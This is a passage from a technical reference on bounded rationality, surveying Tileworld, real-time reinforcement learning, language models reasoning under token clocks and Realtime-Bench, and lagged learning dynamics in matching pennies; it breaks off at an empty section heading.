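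When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both fixed strategies at every level of dynamism. As planning took longer, its effectiveness approached the bold agent's, and at a planning time of 4 the two were similar. Schut and Wooldridge still consider the adaptive agent better there because it made far fewer moves. But making fewer moves is an advantage only if moves carry a penalty, and in their grid they carry none. The argument would have been stronger in Pollack's version, where moving burns fuel.

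The adaptive agent also reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, which is odd for an agent that weighs the benefit of reconsidering against the time it takes. Schut and Wooldridge reason that more can happen during a longer planning period, so the agent should check earlier. This is true, but longer planning also makes each check take more time, and the rule above has no term for this, although their general formula does. The rule also overestimates the value of new holes because it underestimates their distance. From the middle of the grid, the nearest of four randomly placed holes is about 4.1 moves away on average, while the rule's estimate is about 1.7. An agent that corrected both errors would reconsider less often, and might do better than the bold agent when planning is slow.

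Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge another demanding condition, that the agent knows the rates of change in advance and that these rates never vary. The process that produces the holes is therefore stationary, even though the holes come and go during the computation. The adaptive agent uses the statistics of this process to judge when a plan is probably out of date.

### What so simple a world can show

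Pollack deliberately chose an artificial grid, giving up realism so that one feature could vary while the rest stayed the same. The direction of an effect can carry over to other environments, especially when the mechanism is as simple as a planner spending four steps out of five planning. The specific numbers can't carry over, because the crossing point at a dynamism of 28 depends on grid size, hole lifetime and the rule for choosing among holes, and Pollack's advantage of 0.1 depends on the scoring. Pollack therefore claims only that filtering works "at least within the Tileworld", and expects the same two opposing effects elsewhere, with a peak that has to be measured again for each application.

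The grid also leaves out how long to plan, which is half of the original question. The agent chooses when to plan, but each round of planning takes a fixed time and finds the best route, so the agent cannot trade the quality of a plan for speed. Agents that learn how long to plan, such as those in *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), need games in which a longer search finds better moves.

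## Game-playing agents in worlds that do not wait

In Tileworld, holes can vanish while the robot is still planning. But most simulated worlds used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, don't change while the agent is choosing an action. The simulator computes one step, passes the new state to the agent and stops until the agent returns an action. Taking an hour per move instead of a millisecond doesn't change the agent's score. Under this *turn-based* protocol, the fixed-environment assumption holds for every decision.

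In the *real-time* protocol, the environment advances at fixed intervals. At each step, it applies the agent's action if one is ready and otherwise applies a default, such as doing nothing or repeating the last move. A slow agent therefore misses steps, and by the time its action takes effect, the environment may no longer be in the state the action was computed for.

### The action in progress as part of the state

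Much of the later work builds on a formal model by Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has exactly one time step to choose an action. While the environment carries out action $a_t$, the agent computes $a_{t+1}$. The two protocols then differ in what the policy $\pi$ depends on:

$$\text{turn-based:}\quad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t), \qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t)$$

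$$\text{real-time:}\quad a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t), \qquad s_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\,|\,s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment and $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state. The real-time policy needs the action in progress as an input because that action helps determine the state in which the next one will take effect. For example, two cars at the same place and speed need different steering commands if one is already turning left and the other right.

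Ramstedt and Pal prove that if the pair $(s_t,a_t)$ is treated as the state, the real-time problem becomes an ordinary turn-based one. The real-time problem is mathematically the same as a problem in which every action arrives one step late. Conversely, a turn-based problem such as chess fits the real-time model if the state records whose turn it is and the board changes only on every other step.

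Their learning algorithm has a close link to the theory of bounded rationality. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots. SAC trains its policy towards probabilities proportional to $e^{q(s,a)/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the estimated value of an action and $\alpha$ is a temperature. This is an equilibrium policy with a uniform prior and precision $\beta = 1/\alpha$. In the real-time version, each possible next state has its own target, proportional to $e^{\beta\gamma v(s_{t+1},a)}$, where $v$ is the value of entering that state with action $a$ in progress and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Training minimises the relative entropy of the policy from these targets, averaged over the possible next states. Only the average logarithm of the targets matters for this, so the best policy is

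$$\pi(a\,|\,s_t,a_t) \propto \exp\Bigl(\beta\gamma\,E_{s_{t+1}}\bigl[v(s_{t+1},a)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

This is the equilibrium policy for the utilities the agent should expect one step later. The expectation depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$, which the agent knows when it starts to compute. So although the state changes during the computation, the expected utilities stay fixed. The fixed-environment assumption therefore holds again for an agent that knows how long its computation will take and how the environment changes in the meantime.

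An algorithm that lacks built-in knowledge of the delay between choosing an action and its taking effect has to learn about it from experience. When Ramstedt and Pal ran ordinary SAC in real-time versions of simulated robot tasks, its performance got worse. They had predicted this because a newly chosen action doesn't affect the next state or reward, so SAC needs two updates of its estimates, instead of one, to learn what the action does. Their own algorithm, which has the one-step delay built in, learned faster than SAC in real time, and in four of six tasks it even beat SAC in the turn-based version. The new algorithm also merges two neural networks into one, which Ramstedt and Pal think explains this last advantage, so the result doesn't show that the delay is harmless.

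### Missed steps and late actions

Large neural networks often need many time steps to choose each action. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divide the resulting loss into three parts: the loss from learning, which turn-based agents also incur; *inaction*, the loss in steps where the default applies; and *delay*, the loss from acting on an old state.

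Suppose an agent needs $n$ steps to compute an action and starts computing the next only after finishing. The default applies in $n-1$ out of every $n$ steps. In the worst case, where the default is always a poor choice, the resulting loss continues at the same rate forever, however well the agent learns.

More hardware can remove the inaction. If a model takes ten steps to choose an action, ten copies started one step apart produce an action at every step. Riemer and colleagues report that staggering copies let them use models several orders of magnitude larger than existing methods could in real-time simulations of Game Boy games such as Pokémon and Tetris.

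But each action is still based on a state that is ten steps old, and extra copies don't help with that. What matters is how predictable the environment is. In the worst case, the delay loss per action grows in line with

$$1 - p_{\min}^{\,n}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the most likely next state, taken at the state and action where this probability is lowest. In a deterministic environment $p_{\min}=1$, and delay costs nothing in principle.

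The two-valued signal from the discussion of prediction illustrates this. If the signal flips with probability 0.1 at each step, an agent that needs one step to respond can match it 90% of the time. An agent that needs five steps can match it 66% of the time, and one that needs ten can match it 55% of the time, little better than guessing. If the signal flips at every step, an agent of any speed can match it every time, as long as it knows its own delay.

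### Choosing how many frames to think

In these models the designer fixes how long the agent computes, but Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose. Their agent plans by *Monte Carlo tree search*, as does AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how good a position is. The search uses both to explore possible continuations in a simulator, returning more often to moves that have turned out well, and then picks the move it has tried most often. Each pass through the tree is one *simulation*. Running more simulations finds better moves but takes longer.

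In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the game keeps moving during the search. The agent therefore needs something to do in the meantime, and it uses a *reflex policy*, which is the same neural network without the search. The network takes about 2 milliseconds to suggest a move, while a frame of the game lasts 111 milliseconds at nine frames per second. A second, much smaller network, the *gate*, decides whether the next search should last one, two, three or four frames. The search runs 32 simulations per frame. If the gate chooses four frames, the sequence is:

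1. The search copies the present state into its simulator and plays out the three moves that the reflex policy is about to make.
2. It compares actions in the state that results, where the planned action will land.
3. Meanwhile, the reflex policy makes those three moves in the real game.
4. In the fourth frame the agent takes the planned action, and the gate chooses again.

In Tetris, a piece falls one row per frame, so it is usually three rows lower by the time the planned action arrives. A search that ignored this might plan a sideways move through a gap the piece has already passed. Muppidi and colleagues' search reproduces both the fall and the reflex moves. The agent therefore chooses an action for the state in which it will act, which extends Ramstedt and Pal's idea from one step to several.

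In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board does not change while the player thinks, so the fixed-environment assumption holds for it. But each simulation uses one tick of a clock shared by all the player's moves, and once the clock runs out, the reflex policy makes the rest.

Muppidi and colleagues trained the planner first, froze it, and then trained the gate by reinforcement learning. The gate sees the game, some of the planner's internal features and the planner's estimate of how well things stand. It learns the value of further computation from the outcome of games, without a separate penalty for time. They compared it with agents that always search for the same length of time, over 100 games each:

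| Game | Best fixed budget | Score of best fixed budget | Score with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The figures for Hex and Go are expected scores in head-to-head play, averaged over five clock settings. In the other three games every agent ran 32 simulations per frame on average, so the gate's advantage didn't come from more computation.

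The gain in Tetris is large, but the gain in Snake is less certain. In a separate set of tests, Muppidi and colleagues blanked out the gate's inputs one at a time. In Snake, the gate scored 15.18 with all its inputs, barely more than the best fixed budget, and 16.14 without the planner's estimate of the position. Differences of about one point in Snake may therefore be mostly chance.

The gate's choices in Tetris help explain its advantage there. It spent one frame searching on nearly empty boards, where almost any placement works, and two or four frames on crowded ones. It never chose three frames, although three was the best fixed budget. Presumably three frames is a compromise that only helps an agent that can't vary its thinking time.

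Muppidi and colleagues describe the gate as planning deeply when the state is dangerous or constrained. This fits Tetris and Snake, but in Pac-Man the gate reacted within one frame when a ghost was close and planned for four frames when the ghosts were far away. Both patterns make sense, because a crowded Tetris board makes a bad placement more harmful without making the piece fall faster, whereas a nearby ghost leaves no time to plan.

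To check that these results didn't depend on simulated time, they ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At nine frames per second, the scores stayed close to those in simulation. The method began to fail when the hardware was too slow for the frame rate. On the slowest processor, an A40, the planner missed half its deadlines in Tetris at 12 frames per second and 0.05% of them at eight.

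The search relies on a perfect simulator, as Muppidi and colleagues acknowledge. If the simulator mispredicted the next few frames, the agent would choose an action for a state that never occurs.

### Language models on a token clock

A language model trained to reason can write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it answers. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested such models in three games that keep running while the model reasons. In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic. In Snake, food appears and soon disappears. In Overcooked, the player prepares soup with a scripted partner. If the model has no action ready, the player keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

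Time in these games is measured in tokens. The game moves one step each time the model has written a set number of them, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. This makes the results independent of the hardware. Apart from a fixed delay, the time a model takes to answer is also almost exactly proportional to the number of tokens it writes. A straight line fitted to the running times of DeepSeek's models explained 99.9% of the variation.

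Wen and colleagues compared several designs built from two DeepSeek models. The *reactive* agent uses V3, which answers without long reasoning, and always responds within one step. The *planning* agent uses R1, which reasons at length and then returns a list of moves. A third design has R1 write a short program that picks moves from the current state. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are averages over the three games at medium difficulty, with 32 runs per game. The last column gives scores for the remedy they propose.

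| Tokens per step | Reactive | Planning | Program | Two threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The planning agent goes from the best single model to the worst as the steps get shorter, partly because it reasons from out-of-date observations. In a game of Snake that Wen and colleagues describe, the model was still analysing the board from step 1 when the game had reached step 3. It correctly worked out that eating the nearest food would lead into a trap, but the snake had moved by then, and the plan steered it into a wall.

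The instructions to the model make this worse. In Freeway, Wen and colleagues ask for a list of moves starting from the turn in which the model begins to reason, so the plan doesn't allow for the time it takes to make. Muppidi and colleagues' planner avoids the problem by predicting the state in which its action will take effect. A language model could in principle do the same in Freeway, because the instructions describe exactly how the cars move, but it would also have to predict the length of its own reasoning.

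Cutting the reasoning short didn't work either. When Wen and colleagues stopped R1's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and made it answer, it scored nearly zero in all three games because it usually hadn't reached a usable move.

Wen and colleagues' remedy, *AgileThinker*, runs two models at once. The planning thread reasons without interruption. Towards the end of each step, the reactive thread reads the latest state of the game and whatever the planning thread has written so far, then chooses a move. They tell the reactive model that this advice may be outdated. The planning thread's view of the board still becomes outdated, but its longer-term conclusions, such as which food leads into a trap, often remain useful.

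Performance depends on how time is divided between the threads. A reactive thread with only 500 tokens can't use the advice, while one with too many finishes early and waits. At 8,000 tokens per step, the best allowance for the reactive thread was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. The second model does more than add computation. When both threads had to share the output of one, the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

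AgileThinker did slightly worse than the reactive agent on the easy levels of Freeway and Snake. With a newer DeepSeek model, V3.2, it also scored lower in two of the three games on hard levels at 4,000 tokens per step. Wen and colleagues also tried a reduced version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in Freeway. They write that combining the two kinds of reasoning helped at every level of time pressure, but their table shows a gain only at 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. At 16,000, Gemini scored 0.76 on its own with capped reasoning and 0.70 in the combined version.

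The steps in these games are also very long. In a test that used real time instead of the token clock, the game advanced once every six minutes, about how long R1 took to write 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker kept its advantage, but a full game of Snake at that pace lasts up to ten hours.

### Training under time pressure

Whereas Wen and colleagues changed only the arrangement around the models, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained the model itself in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*. They used Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and the games Frogger, in which a frog crosses lanes of traffic, and Snake. Both games again advance by token count, but the steps are much shorter, ranging from 400 tokens down to 50, which is enough for two or three sentences.

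They first trained an agent in the usual way, in games that paused while it reasoned. At the highest time pressure this agent lost at least 97% of its reward on every task. They then added three changes to its training, one after another. These are the average rewards on the Snake tasks used in training, with new starting positions and a maximum of 1:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
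|---|---|---|---|
| Game pauses during reasoning | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| + game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| + new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| + gradually rising time pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The first change was to train the agent in games that continue while it reasons. This accounts for 0.53 of the total gain of 0.83 at 50 tokens. Long reasoning has no disadvantage in a paused game, so training in one gave the agent no incentive to answer quickly.

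At first the agent saw the game only after it had acted, so it could spend several steps reasoning about an out-of-date board. Schneider and colleagues next inserted each new state into the agent's text while it was reasoning. The agent could then revise its plan, much like a sampler that looks up the current utilities at every draw. This raised the reward by 0.38 at 200 tokens per step but by only 0.05 at 50, where the agent may have had too little time to use each new state before the next one arrived.

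Finally, they began training at 1,600 tokens per step and shortened the steps by a fixed proportion every 40 rounds, about 20% for a target of 50 tokens. This added nothing at a target of 200 tokens, 0.33 at 100 and 0.25 at 50. An agent that starts with long steps can learn the game before it has to learn to hurry, instead of learning both at once.

The sizes of these gains depend on the order in which Schneider and colleagues added the changes, since they didn't test each one alone. The gains also carry over only partly to new tasks. In a version of Snake that the agent had never practised, where it had to eat numbered food in order, the four rewards at 50 tokens were 0.01, 0.52, 0.57 and 0.60, with rising time pressure adding only 0.03.

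Schneider and colleagues also examined how agents fail in a Frogger task that none of them had practised. They distinguished failures caused by the agent's own move from failures that happened while the agent did nothing, such as when a car hits a frog that is still deciding. For comparison, they trained an agent with a fixed cap on its reasoning, which had to give an answer within every step. At 50 tokens per step, the games ended as follows:

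| Agent | Failed while not acting | Failed by its own move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in paused games | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| All three changes | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent trained in paused games never made a wrong move at any speed. In Riemer and colleagues' terms, its loss in this task came from inaction, not from acting on an old state. The capped agent always moved in time but often moved into a car. The agent with all three changes made both kinds of error but won almost three times as often as the capped one.

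Schneider and colleagues also tested AgileThinker, and it did poorly, winning an average of 18% of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' results, because they used far larger models and their shortest step was 4,000 tokens, compared with 50 here. At 50 tokens, the reactive thread has hardly any room to read the planner's output and respond to it.

The gradual schedule requires control over the speed of the environment. Schneider and colleagues point out that nobody has this control in the physical world, though a robot could still practise in a slowed-down simulation. In their experiments, the schedule also ended at the test speed, so the results don't show how well an agent copes with a speed it wasn't trained for.

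### Lost reward and dissipated utility

The studies by Muppidi, Wen, Schneider and their colleagues all use games and measure lost reward, not dissipated utility. A game score is the combined result of many moves, with nothing subtracted for computation.

The agent's own moves also change the game, a possibility that Grau-Moya and colleagues' model excludes. A snake that eats gets longer, and a badly placed Tetris piece makes every later piece harder to place. The 97% loss in Schneider and colleagues' experiment is therefore not a share of the free energy difference, and an early mistake that ends the game can account for much of the loss.

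For a single decision, researchers could probably estimate a language model's dissipated utility with the test that Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed for people. They would freeze a game in one state and compare the answers the model gives with unlimited tokens to those it gives with 50, counting the default action as its answer whenever it gave none in time. The test is easier to run on a language model than on a person because the model can start every trial with no memory of the others.

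### The same models with the clock stopped

In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without time pressure, though they didn't estimate dissipated utility. Their 50 tasks are 20 games and 30 simulated websites, where a model might have to win an auction or reserve a cinema seat before someone else takes it.

The experiments used three clocks. The *paused clock* stops the task while the model computes, as in the turn-based protocol. The *wall clock* runs in real time. The *token clock* advances the task by one second for every 64 tokens, so a given amount of reasoning takes the same task time for every model, however fast its servers are. A model that writes 640 tokens before acting is responding to a screen that is ten seconds old.

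With a high setting for reasoning effort, two of the leading models completed the following shares of the tasks:

| Model | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could complete 35 of the 50 tasks when time was paused. Under the wall clock, Claude Opus 5 completed seven. Most of this drop also occurred under the token clock, so slow servers explain only part of it. Faster hardware would help, but at 64 tokens per second these models still reason for too long or at the wrong moments.

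More reasoning effort improved the results of all six models that Tang and colleagues tested with the clock paused. When the clock kept running, it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Speed alone wasn't enough. Jev 1.13, a model that returns a decision without writing out its reasoning, responded in less than a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks. The best model by this measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached 36%. The highest success rate for single attempts with the clock running was 44%.

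Tang and colleagues also gave the tasks to 27 people. In the games, people succeeded 72% of the time and the best model 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the websites, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%, although Tang and colleagues had meant the tasks to be feasible for people. They suggest that people needed longer to understand the unfamiliar rules. If so, people on the websites, like the models in the games, were still working out what to do when the chance had passed.

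## Two players who adapt to each other

In Tetris, the player's moves change the board, but the rules for how pieces fall stay the same. An opponent who learns, however, can respond to the player's habits. Grau-Moya and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that something outside the agent drives the changes in utility. The agent may carry its prior from one decision to the next, but its action in the first does not affect the utilities in the second.

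### Where the results need outside change

Suppose an agent with $\beta = 1$ chooses each of two actions with equal probability, and then the utility of one action rises by 1 and the utility of the other falls by 1. If the change comes from outside, the old policy gains nothing on average. The agent therefore dissipates the whole free energy difference, $\log\cosh 1 \approx 0.43$, which equals the relative entropy of the old policy from the new one.

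Now suppose the world always takes the unit from whichever action the agent has just chosen. The agent loses 1 every time and dissipates 1.43, although the relative entropy is still 0.43. The Jarzynski equality also fails, because the average of $e^{\beta U}$ is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ instead of the required 1.54. Both results average $\Delta U(x)$ over the agent's possible actions, which assumes that $\Delta U$ is the same function whichever action the agent takes.

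An opponent who responds only to the agent's earlier behaviour is less of a problem for the theory. The utilities in each round are already fixed when the agent draws its action, so the formula for dissipated utility still holds for that round. But the agent's policy in one round helps to determine its utilities in the next.

### An opponent inside a fixed problem

The theory can represent opponents. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, give every branching point of a decision tree its own $\beta$. The agent's own choices have a positive $\beta$, chance events have $\beta = 0$, and an opponent's choices have a negative $\beta$. The usual formula, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$, gives the value of every point. At an opponent's point, this value approaches that of the worst outcome as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity. A backgammon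 tree needs all three kinds of point because the game has two players and dice.

A negative $\beta$ can also represent the opponent's search effort. The opponent draws several outcomes and picks the worst one for the agent, and more draws correspond to a more negative $\beta$.

For example, let a risky move allow the opponent to choose between outcomes worth −2 and 5 to the agent, and a safe move between 0 and 1. With even priors, the values are:

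| Opponent's $\beta$ | Risky move | Safe move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.38 |
| −5 | −1.86 | 0.14 |
| → −∞ | −2.00 | 0 |

A precise agent takes the risky move against a weak opponent and the safe one against a strong opponent.

The opponent's $\beta$ is the agent's estimate, which Grau-Moya and Braun call "presumed rationality". It is set before the agent starts to compute, like the tree and the rewards, so the fixed-environment assumption still holds. The modelled opponent can be strong or weak, but it never learns. If the agent opened a thousand games with the same move, the opponent's replies would have the same probabilities in the last game as in the first.

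In such a tree, the opponent also replies to a move it has already seen. In *matching pennies*, two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player could see the first coin, heads and tails would be equally bad for the first player at any negative $\beta$, so the first player would have no reason to depart from the prior. The real game is difficult because each player tries to detect the other's habits, which the tree can't represent.

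### An equilibrium between two bounded players

Game theorists usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs*, note that, unlike ordinary utility maximisation, this concept "cannot assume a static environment". Each player's best policy depends on the other's.

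The version for players with limited precision is the *logit equilibrium*, the most common form of the quantal response equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two policies, with priors $p_0$ and $q_0$, precisions $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$. The pair is in equilibrium if

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z_1}\,p_0(x)\,e^{\beta_1\sum_y q(y)U_1(x,y)}, \qquad q(y) = \frac{1}{Z_2}\,q_0(y)\,e^{\beta_2\sum_x p(x)U_2(x,y)}$$

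So each player's policy is the equilibrium policy for the utilities that the other player's policy creates. The standard logit equilibrium has uniform priors. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) uses the form with non-uniform priors. As precision rises without limit, the logit equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies with even priors, the only logit equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, whatever their precision. The definition doesn't determine whether players who adapt to each other will reach this equilibrium.

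### Matching pennies with a lag

In a calculation made for this reference, two lagging players, both with precision $\beta$, play the game. In each round, each player starts again from an even prior and uses the equilibrium policy for the other's policy in the previous round.

Let $p$ and $q$ now be the players' probabilities of heads, and measure their deviations from even odds by $u = 2p-1$ and $v = 2q-1$. Heads is worth $v$ to the first player on average, and tails is worth $-v$. The next policy therefore gives heads the probability $e^{\beta v}/(e^{\beta v}+e^{-\beta v})$. The second player's payoffs have the opposite sign, so

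$$u' = \tanh(\beta v), \qquad v' = -\tanh(\beta u)$$

After two rounds, the first player's deviation is $-\tanh(\beta\tanh(\beta u))$. For $\beta \le 1$, this is always smaller in size than $u$, so play settles at even odds. For $\beta > 1$, small deviations grow until they reach the size $u^*$ that solves $u^* = \tanh(\beta u^*)$. The sign flips every two rounds, so from almost any start, play ends in a cycle of four rounds. At $\beta = 2$, starting with heads at 60% for both players, the rounds go as follows:

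| Round | First player's chance of heads | Second player's chance of heads | First player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.73 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.92 |

The swings are smaller just above the threshold. At $\beta = 1.1$, the probabilities move between 0.75 and 0.25.

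Over a full cycle, both players average a payoff of zero, just as they would at even odds. Computation reduces each player's net payoff by about 0.30 per round at $\beta = 2$. Two players who never computed would also average zero, but without this reduction.

Each player also dissipates about 0.92 per round on average, all of it in the rounds the player tends to lose. In the earlier models, an agent could recover its dissipated utility by adapting in time, but here only one of the players can. If the second player saw the first player's new policy and adapted before acting, the second player would win 0.92 every round at the first player's expense. If both could do this, the only consistent pair of policies would be for both to play even odds, and neither would win anything.

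The players also become predictable. At $\beta = 2$, an outsider who had noticed the cycle could guess each coin correctly 98% of the time. When the players settle at even odds, watching them wouldn't help an outsider guess, but someone who replaced the second player could still exploit the first player's lag. By alternating heads and tails, the newcomer would always differ from the coin that the first player is trying to match, and would win $\tanh\beta$ per round. At $\beta = 1$, where two lagging players would settle at even odds, that is 0.76.

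Slower adaptation removes the cycle. Suppose both players move only a share $s$ of the way from their old policy to the new one in each round. Near even odds, the deviations then die out if

$$s < \frac{2}{1+\beta^2}$$

At $\beta = 2$ the limit is 0.4. Adapting only partly wastes more utility when a change comes from outside and continues in one direction, but it can lead two players to settle into fixed strategies when they cause the changes themselves.

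### Players who carry their policy forward

The players above start each computation from an even prior, which pulls them towards even odds. That pull disappears if each policy instead becomes the prior for the next round, as in the exponential-weights rule.

Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, studied this rule in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that if the equilibrium gives every action some probability, the relative entropy between the equilibrium and the players' policies never falls. The policies move away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability.

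In matching pennies, this result has a direct link to dissipated utility, which the following derivation works out. Let $a = \frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $b = \frac12\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so that $u = \tanh a$ and $v = \tanh b$. The updates are then

$$a' = a + \beta v, \qquad b' = b - \beta u$$

The total relative entropy between even odds and the two policies is $D = \log\cosh a + \log\cosh b$. With each round's payoffs as the change in utility, the free energy differences are

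$$\Delta F_1 = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\cosh a'}{\cosh a}, \qquad \Delta F_2 = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\cosh b'}{\cosh b}$$

Their sum is $(D'-D)/\beta$. The two average payoffs add up to zero, so this sum is also the players' total dissipated utility:

$$D' - D = \beta\,\bigl(\overline{U}_{\text{diss},1} + \overline{U}_{\text{diss},2}\bigr)$$

The distance from equilibrium therefore grows in exact proportion to the utility the two players waste through lag. That waste is positive except at even odds, so the players move away from equilibrium at any positive precision, including values at which players who return to an even prior would settle. With $\beta = 0.1$, a small deviation from even odds completes a cycle in about 63 rounds and doubles in size in about 139.

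Shrinking the steps over time doesn't necessarily help. The results in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* extend to decreasing step sizes, to related learning rules and to networks of more than two players. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that policies also diverge when players update on the actions they draw at random, instead of on each other's probabilities.

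This behaviour is easy to miss if you look only at averages. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* explains that the players' average policies and payoffs come close to their equilibrium values, and that a small enough step size makes the remaining error as small as desired. But the policies they actually use spiral outwards. In matching pennies, an average of 50% heads can come from a long run of heads followed by a long run of tails, so the average isn't a reliable guide to how a player will act in the next round.

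Some rules do converge. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) sorts learning rules for zero-sum games into those that converge, those that diverge and those that cycle, and stresses that the choice of rule decides the outcome. *Optimistic* rules are among those that can converge. They use the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next round's and correct the forecast afterwards. In the exponential-weights rule, this means replacing the latest utilities $U_t$ in the exponent with

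$$U_t + (U_t - U_{t-1}) = 2U_t - U_{t-1}$$

In matching pennies with $\beta = 0.1$, small deviations grow by about 0.5% per round under the ordinary rule and shrink by about 0.5% under the optimistic one. The optimistic rule's forecast only has to be slightly better than no forecast, because the outward drift it must offset is small. With large steps the forecast overshoots, and near even odds the optimistic rule stops converging at a $\beta$ of about 0.58.

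### People who play each other

Experiments with robotic handles offer some evidence on whether people settle or cycle. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, let two people push against forces that depended on both their movements. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium. But when a single person played both roles, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution, which is better for both sides.

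In the matching-pennies experiment of Lindig-León and colleagues, 16 people played in pairs. Each player moved a handle forward to a target bar, and the sideways positions of both handles determined how strongly the robot resisted each player. Players felt only the resistance on their own handle and couldn't see their partner's movements. The payoffs changed places every 40 trials, so people had to relearn the game 20 times.

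The average position stayed near the middle, which corresponds to even odds. People tended to repeat their own previous response, but their partner's previous response did not predict what they did next. The four-round cycle would produce the opposite pattern. At $\beta = 2$, a player's coin would have a correlation of about 0.92 in absolute value with the other player's previous coin and zero with the player's own previous coin.

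So these pairs were probably not in such a cycle. But they may not have learned the equilibrium either, since people who haven't learned anything also start near the middle, as Lindig-León and colleagues acknowledge. They found clearer signs of learning in a version with unequal payoffs, where one player's average position moved from 0.5 to about 0.8, the equilibrium value they give.

The learning model that fitted best across their games penalised players for departing from their usual or previous behaviour. This tendency to repeat oneself is compatible with slow, partial adaptation, which would keep two players from cycling. But players who can't see each other's moves also have little chance to overreact to them. Showing players each other's choices, without changing the forces, would help separate the two explanations.

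Lindig-León and colleagues tested the logit equilibrium with three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. All three have the same Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect, but the first player loses more by cooperating in some versions than in others. The logit equilibrium predicts that the first player will defect more often in those versions and that the second player's behaviour will stay the same. Both predictions held. The fitted precisions were 2.14 for the first player and 3.04 for the second.

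Non-uniform priors improved the fit, and the researchers estimated them from where people placed their hands at the start of the first trials in each block. Ortega and Stocker's puzzle experiment had no separate measurement of the priors.

But these results are weak evidence about whether mutual adaptation settles in general, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is an easy case. In the standard version, each player faces a resistance of 3 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. A player who defects alone faces none, and the partner faces 10. Defecting therefore lowers a player's resistance by 3 whatever the partner does, so the player's best choice stays the same as the partner learns. In matching pennies, the better choice depends entirely on what the other player does, so it can change as that player learns.

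### A market that responds to its traders

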